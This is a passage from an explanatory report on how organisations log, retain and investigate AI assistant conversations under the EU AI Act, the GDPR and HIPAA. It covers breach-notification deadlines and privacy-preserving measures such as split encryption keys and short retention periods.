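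If one conversation in 10,000 contains a disclosure, an archive the size of 302.ai's, with 144,000 conversations, would help to investigate about 14 disclosures. But one wrong setting could expose every conversation in the archive.

### Duties to keep records

The EU's AI Act requires organisations to keep logs only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to keep these logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep the logs for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The duty covers only logs under their control, so a deployer does not have to keep a log that exists only on the provider's servers.

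None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system in use before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Assistants change often, so the exemption may not last long, though it is unclear whether replacing the underlying model would end it.

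Even where the duty applies, the log may not contain what an investigator needs. *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires a record of events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but it lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. It does not explicitly require the text of prompts or answers, so a company could plausibly comply with a log like Copilot's, which leaves the text out.

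Some companies may also not keep their logs for long enough. Copilot's standard audit log lasts up to 180 days, but six calendar months are always 181 to 184 days. A company that relied on that log for a high-risk use would fall a few days short of the six-month retention period.

In the United States, the security rule under the health privacy law HIPAA requires hospitals, insurers and their contractors to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. This covers an assistant that reads patient records, whether or not anyone regards it as high-risk. The rule does not specify what a log entry must contain. Organisations must keep their written policies, and records of the actions the rule requires them to document, for six years, but there is no separate period for raw logs. A hospital could therefore have six years of reports on its log reviews but not the text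 of what the assistant told a nurse last year.

### Does an office assistant count as high-risk?

An assistant that only drafts emails and searches files would normally fall outside the AI Act's logging duties. But a general assistant can also screen job applicants, decide on promotions or dismissals, and evaluate employees' performance, all of which Annex III lists as high-risk uses.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an assistant counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, because the Commission will treat those uses as part of its intended purpose. Excluding these uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertising shows the assistant ranking job applicants.

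On this reading, many ordinary office assistants could be high-risk unless their providers rewrite their marketing. The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and invited comments until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). There seems to be no final version yet. The guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

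A customer can also create the duty for itself. If a provider clearly excludes use in recruitment but a company uses the assistant to rank job applicants, the company has changed the assistant's purpose and may take on the provider's obligations as well as its own.

If the company in the Leeds example operates only in the UK, the Act would not apply to it. It would have to decide for itself what to record, within the limits of data protection law.

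### Limits on keeping and reading conversations

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets an organisation keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires. This principle, called storage limitation, sets no fixed time limit. Investigating leaks is a legitimate purpose, but the organisation has to explain why it needs, say, a year of full conversations rather than three months. The chance that the data might be useful one day is a poor explanation. The UK has kept this principle.

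For high-risk systems, datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* describes the six-month minimum as a "legal baseline" for setting retention periods. That is reasonable for the events that Article 12 covers, but it is a weaker argument for keeping every prompt and answer, because Article 12 does not require them.

A lawful reason to store conversations does not give every manager a right to read them. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of an employer that had monitored an engineer's messages on a work account, including private ones to his brother and fiancée. The court found that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his privacy. It told national courts in such cases to ask whether the employer had warned the employee beforehand, how much it read, what reason it had and whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

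Under these criteria, the Leeds investigation is easy to defend if the company told staff that it might review their conversations. The investigator read the one answer that the audit log pointed to. Searching every employee's conversations for signs of disloyalty would be much harder to justify. National law can add limits. In Germany, for example, a works council has a say in introducing technical systems that can monitor employees. The AI Act requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

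Employees may read some of the records too. The GDPR gives people a right to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them, with exceptions to protect others. Marsh could ask for the stored conversation about the lease. If Marsh and the assistant had discussed a colleague, that colleague could ask for the parts about them. The more text a company keeps, the more it may have to search and redact to answer a request.

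Some customers choose a contract under which the provider retains no prompts or answers. This reduces the number of copies, but it also leaves the provider with no prompts or answers to give investigators. Unless the customer keeps its own record, a disclosure may be impossible to reconstruct.

The customer must also trust the provider to honour the contract. When Dragos planted fake secrets in prompts, some leaked through providers that were supposed to retain nothing. McDaniel (2026), in *Dragos Canary Study*, reports that attackers tested stolen Amazon cloud keys within hours, and calls zero retention "a promise, not a control". McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells tools for keeping secrets out of prompts, but the conclusion follows from the test. A customer cannot inspect a provider's servers, and deleting a prompt does not help if an attacker has already copied it.

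### When a disclosure becomes a notifiable breach

The Leeds closure is a business secret and not personal data, so telling Marsh about it would not trigger a GDPR notification. That would change if the memo also named twelve employees about to lose their jobs and the assistant gave Marsh the names.

The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. The disclosure can be accidental, and the recipient can be a colleague. If an assistant gave Marsh the twelve names because of a faulty permission setting, the disclosure would probably be a personal data breach.

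The case would be harder if the company had mistakenly let all staff open the memo. Giving everyone access was probably itself the security failure, though the company could argue that its security worked as configured. No data protection authority seems to have published a decision in 2025 or 2026 that settles this for an assistant's answers.

| Rule | When the organisation must notify | Whom it must tell | Deadline |
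|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Unless a risk to people is unlikely | The data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible |
| GDPR, serious cases | If a high risk to people is likely | The affected people as well | Without undue delay |
| Proposed GDPR change | If a high risk to people is likely | The data protection authority | 96 hours |
| HIPAA | Unless it can show a low probability that the data was compromised | The affected patients and the US health department | 60 days after discovery for patients |

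The proposed change would raise the threshold for notifying the authority as well as extend the deadline (LexBlog, 2025). For assistants, the higher threshold probably matters more than the longer deadline. If one answer reveals a colleague's salary to one other employee, the company may have to notify the authority today but not under the new rule. According to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*, the European Parliament still listed the proposal as awaiting a committee decision in summer 2026, so the 72-hour rule remains in force.

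Under the 2023 guidelines of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, the 72 hours start when the organisation is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data, even if the disclosure happened months earlier. After a first report, the organisation may investigate briefly to find out whether a breach occurred, but it has to begin promptly.

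Suppose a colleague tells the company at 4 p.m. on Friday that the assistant has been naming people who will lose their jobs. At 10 a.m. on Monday, an investigator reads the stored answer to Marsh and finds the twelve names. The company becomes aware at that point and has until 10 a.m. on Thursday. If the colleague had attached a screenshot on Friday and somebody had immediately recognised the names from the memo, the deadline would be 4 p.m. on Monday, because weekends count. If the company left the report unread for a month, it could not expect the authority to accept that the period had not started.

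An outside provider that handles data on a company's behalf must tell the company about a breach without undue delay. The Board interprets the company's own 72 hours as starting when the provider informs it. If the GDPR applied to the manufacturer that used 302.ai, the manufacturer probably had to assess the exposure of its customers' chats, even though the open folder belonged to somebody else. The file names missing from Microsoft's logs disclosed no personal data by themselves, so the duty to report breaches probably did not require Microsoft to tell customers about the gap.

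### Reporting a breach that the logs cannot settle

Under the GDPR, an organisation can notify before it knows everything. It must give approximate numbers where possible and may supply information in phases. Hickman, a lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026), expects the longer deadline to make "very little difference" to most companies because first reports will still be very general, with the details following after an investigation.

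Suppose an audit log shows that an assistant opened a payroll file for unauthorised employees in 40 conversations. The assistant's answers survive for 25 of these, and six of them reveal salaries. The company can report six confirmed disclosures and a maximum of 21, since the 15 missing answers could all have revealed salaries too. If the file lists 300 employees and the six answers name nine of them, the company can report nine people as confirmed affected and up to 300 as possibly affected.

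Six out of 25 is 24%, which suggests three or four more disclosures among the 15 missing conversations. The company should label this as an estimate and still give the maximum, because users may have deleted the conversations that embarrassed them.

If no text survives, the company knows only that the assistant read the file for people who should not have had it. The Board's guidelines give the example of a lost USB stick with unencrypted data. The owner usually cannot find out whether anyone has read the data, but still has to notify because the stick is certainly lost. An assistant's log gives less certainty, since the model may have opened the payroll file and then answered a question about holidays. But to rely on the exemption, the company must still show that a risk to people is unlikely, which is difficult without the answers. Notifying and explaining the gap in the records is usually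 safer.

HIPAA presumes that an improper disclosure is a breach unless the organisation shows, through a risk assessment, a low probability that the data was compromised. One factor in the assessment is whether anyone actually acquired or viewed the data. A hospital that has deleted the assistant's answer may be unable to show that it revealed nothing, and may have to notify patients about a leak that never happened.

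The GDPR also requires the organisation to document every breach, including those it does not report, so that the authority can check its decision. This record can consist of message identifiers, times, the kinds of data involved and the reasons for the decision, without another copy of the leaked text.

### Keeping less and reading less

A company can reduce the risk without giving up the evidence by separating the audit log from the text of the conversations. It encrypts each conversation with a separate key and gives the investigator only the log. In the Leeds case, the investigator searches the log for the memo's identifier, finds one conversation and asks a second person, such as the data protection officer, for its key. The officer records the reason and releases only that key, so the other 999,999 conversations stay encrypted.

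To prevent either person from opening a conversation alone, the company can split each key in two. If *K* is the key, the software generates a random string *A* of the same length and calculates

*B* = *K* ⊕ *A*,

where ⊕ compares the strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. If *K* is 1011 and *A* is 0110, then *B* is 1101. Each half alone is a random string that reveals nothing about *K*, but combining them as *A* ⊕ *B* restores it. Real keys have at least 128 bits.

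This would have helped in a case like 302.ai's, provided the keys were stored elsewhere. Ordinary disk encryption would not have helped, because the storage service decrypts files for anyone with permission to read them, and an open folder gives everyone that permission. The method's weakness is that it depends on the log, so during the Copilot logging fault nobody would have known which key to ask for.

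Hashed matching can preserve some evidence after the text is deleted. The company keeps fingerprints of each answer's word sequences for longer than it keeps the conversation, and calculates them with a secret key so that people without the key can't use them to test guesses about the text. A year later, an investigator could still detect that an answer had copied a paragraph of the memo, but not that it had paraphrased one, as Marsh's answer did.

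The simplest measure is to delete conversations sooner. The right period depends on how long leaks take to come to light. If the delay follows an exponential distribution with an average of *τ* days, and the company keeps text for *R* days, the share of leaks whose text still exists on discovery is

1 − e^(−*R*/*τ*).

The table uses two invented figures, an average delay of 60 days and a million answers a year. Nobody seems to have published real delays for assistants.

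| Text kept for | Answers in storage | Leaks discovered while the text still exists |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 82,000 | 39% |
| 90 days | 247,000 | 78% |
| 180 days | 493,000 | 95% |
| 365 days | 1,000,000 | 99.8% |

Extending retention from 180 days to a year doubles the amount of text at risk and saves the evidence for only about one more leak in 20. The longer period would be much more valuable if leaks took six months on average to surface, so a company should record how long its own leaks took.

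Short retention requires a *legal hold*, an order that suspends deletion of material relevant to a dispute or inquiry. The hold should start before anyone interviews a suspect, and it should be narrow. In the Leeds case, it could cover every conversation in which the assistant opened the memo, along with Marsh's conversations from the same weeks. A hold on everything defeats the purpose of short retention, as it did for OpenAI's users when a court ordered the company to preserve chats it would normally have deleted.

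A company can also have a model summarise each conversation, then delete the original. Anthropic's Clio, described in 2024, summarises conversations, groups similar ones and shows analysts only descriptions of groups that include enough different users. In a test on artificial conversations, Clio recovered their known topics with 94% accuracy. This approach would suit a company that wants to know whether employees often ask about redundancy. It would hide Marsh's conversation by design, because only one employee received the news.

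Summaries of single conversations keep more detail, but "Employee asked about a lease and got advice to keep it short" would be an accurate summary of Marsh's conversation and would omit the disclosure. A model could instead check each answer against a list of current secrets before the company deletes it, and the company could store only the verdicts and the text of suspicious answers. This would have worked for the Leeds closure if somebody had put it on the list before Marsh asked. The company could not later check the deleted answers for a secret it had left off the list.
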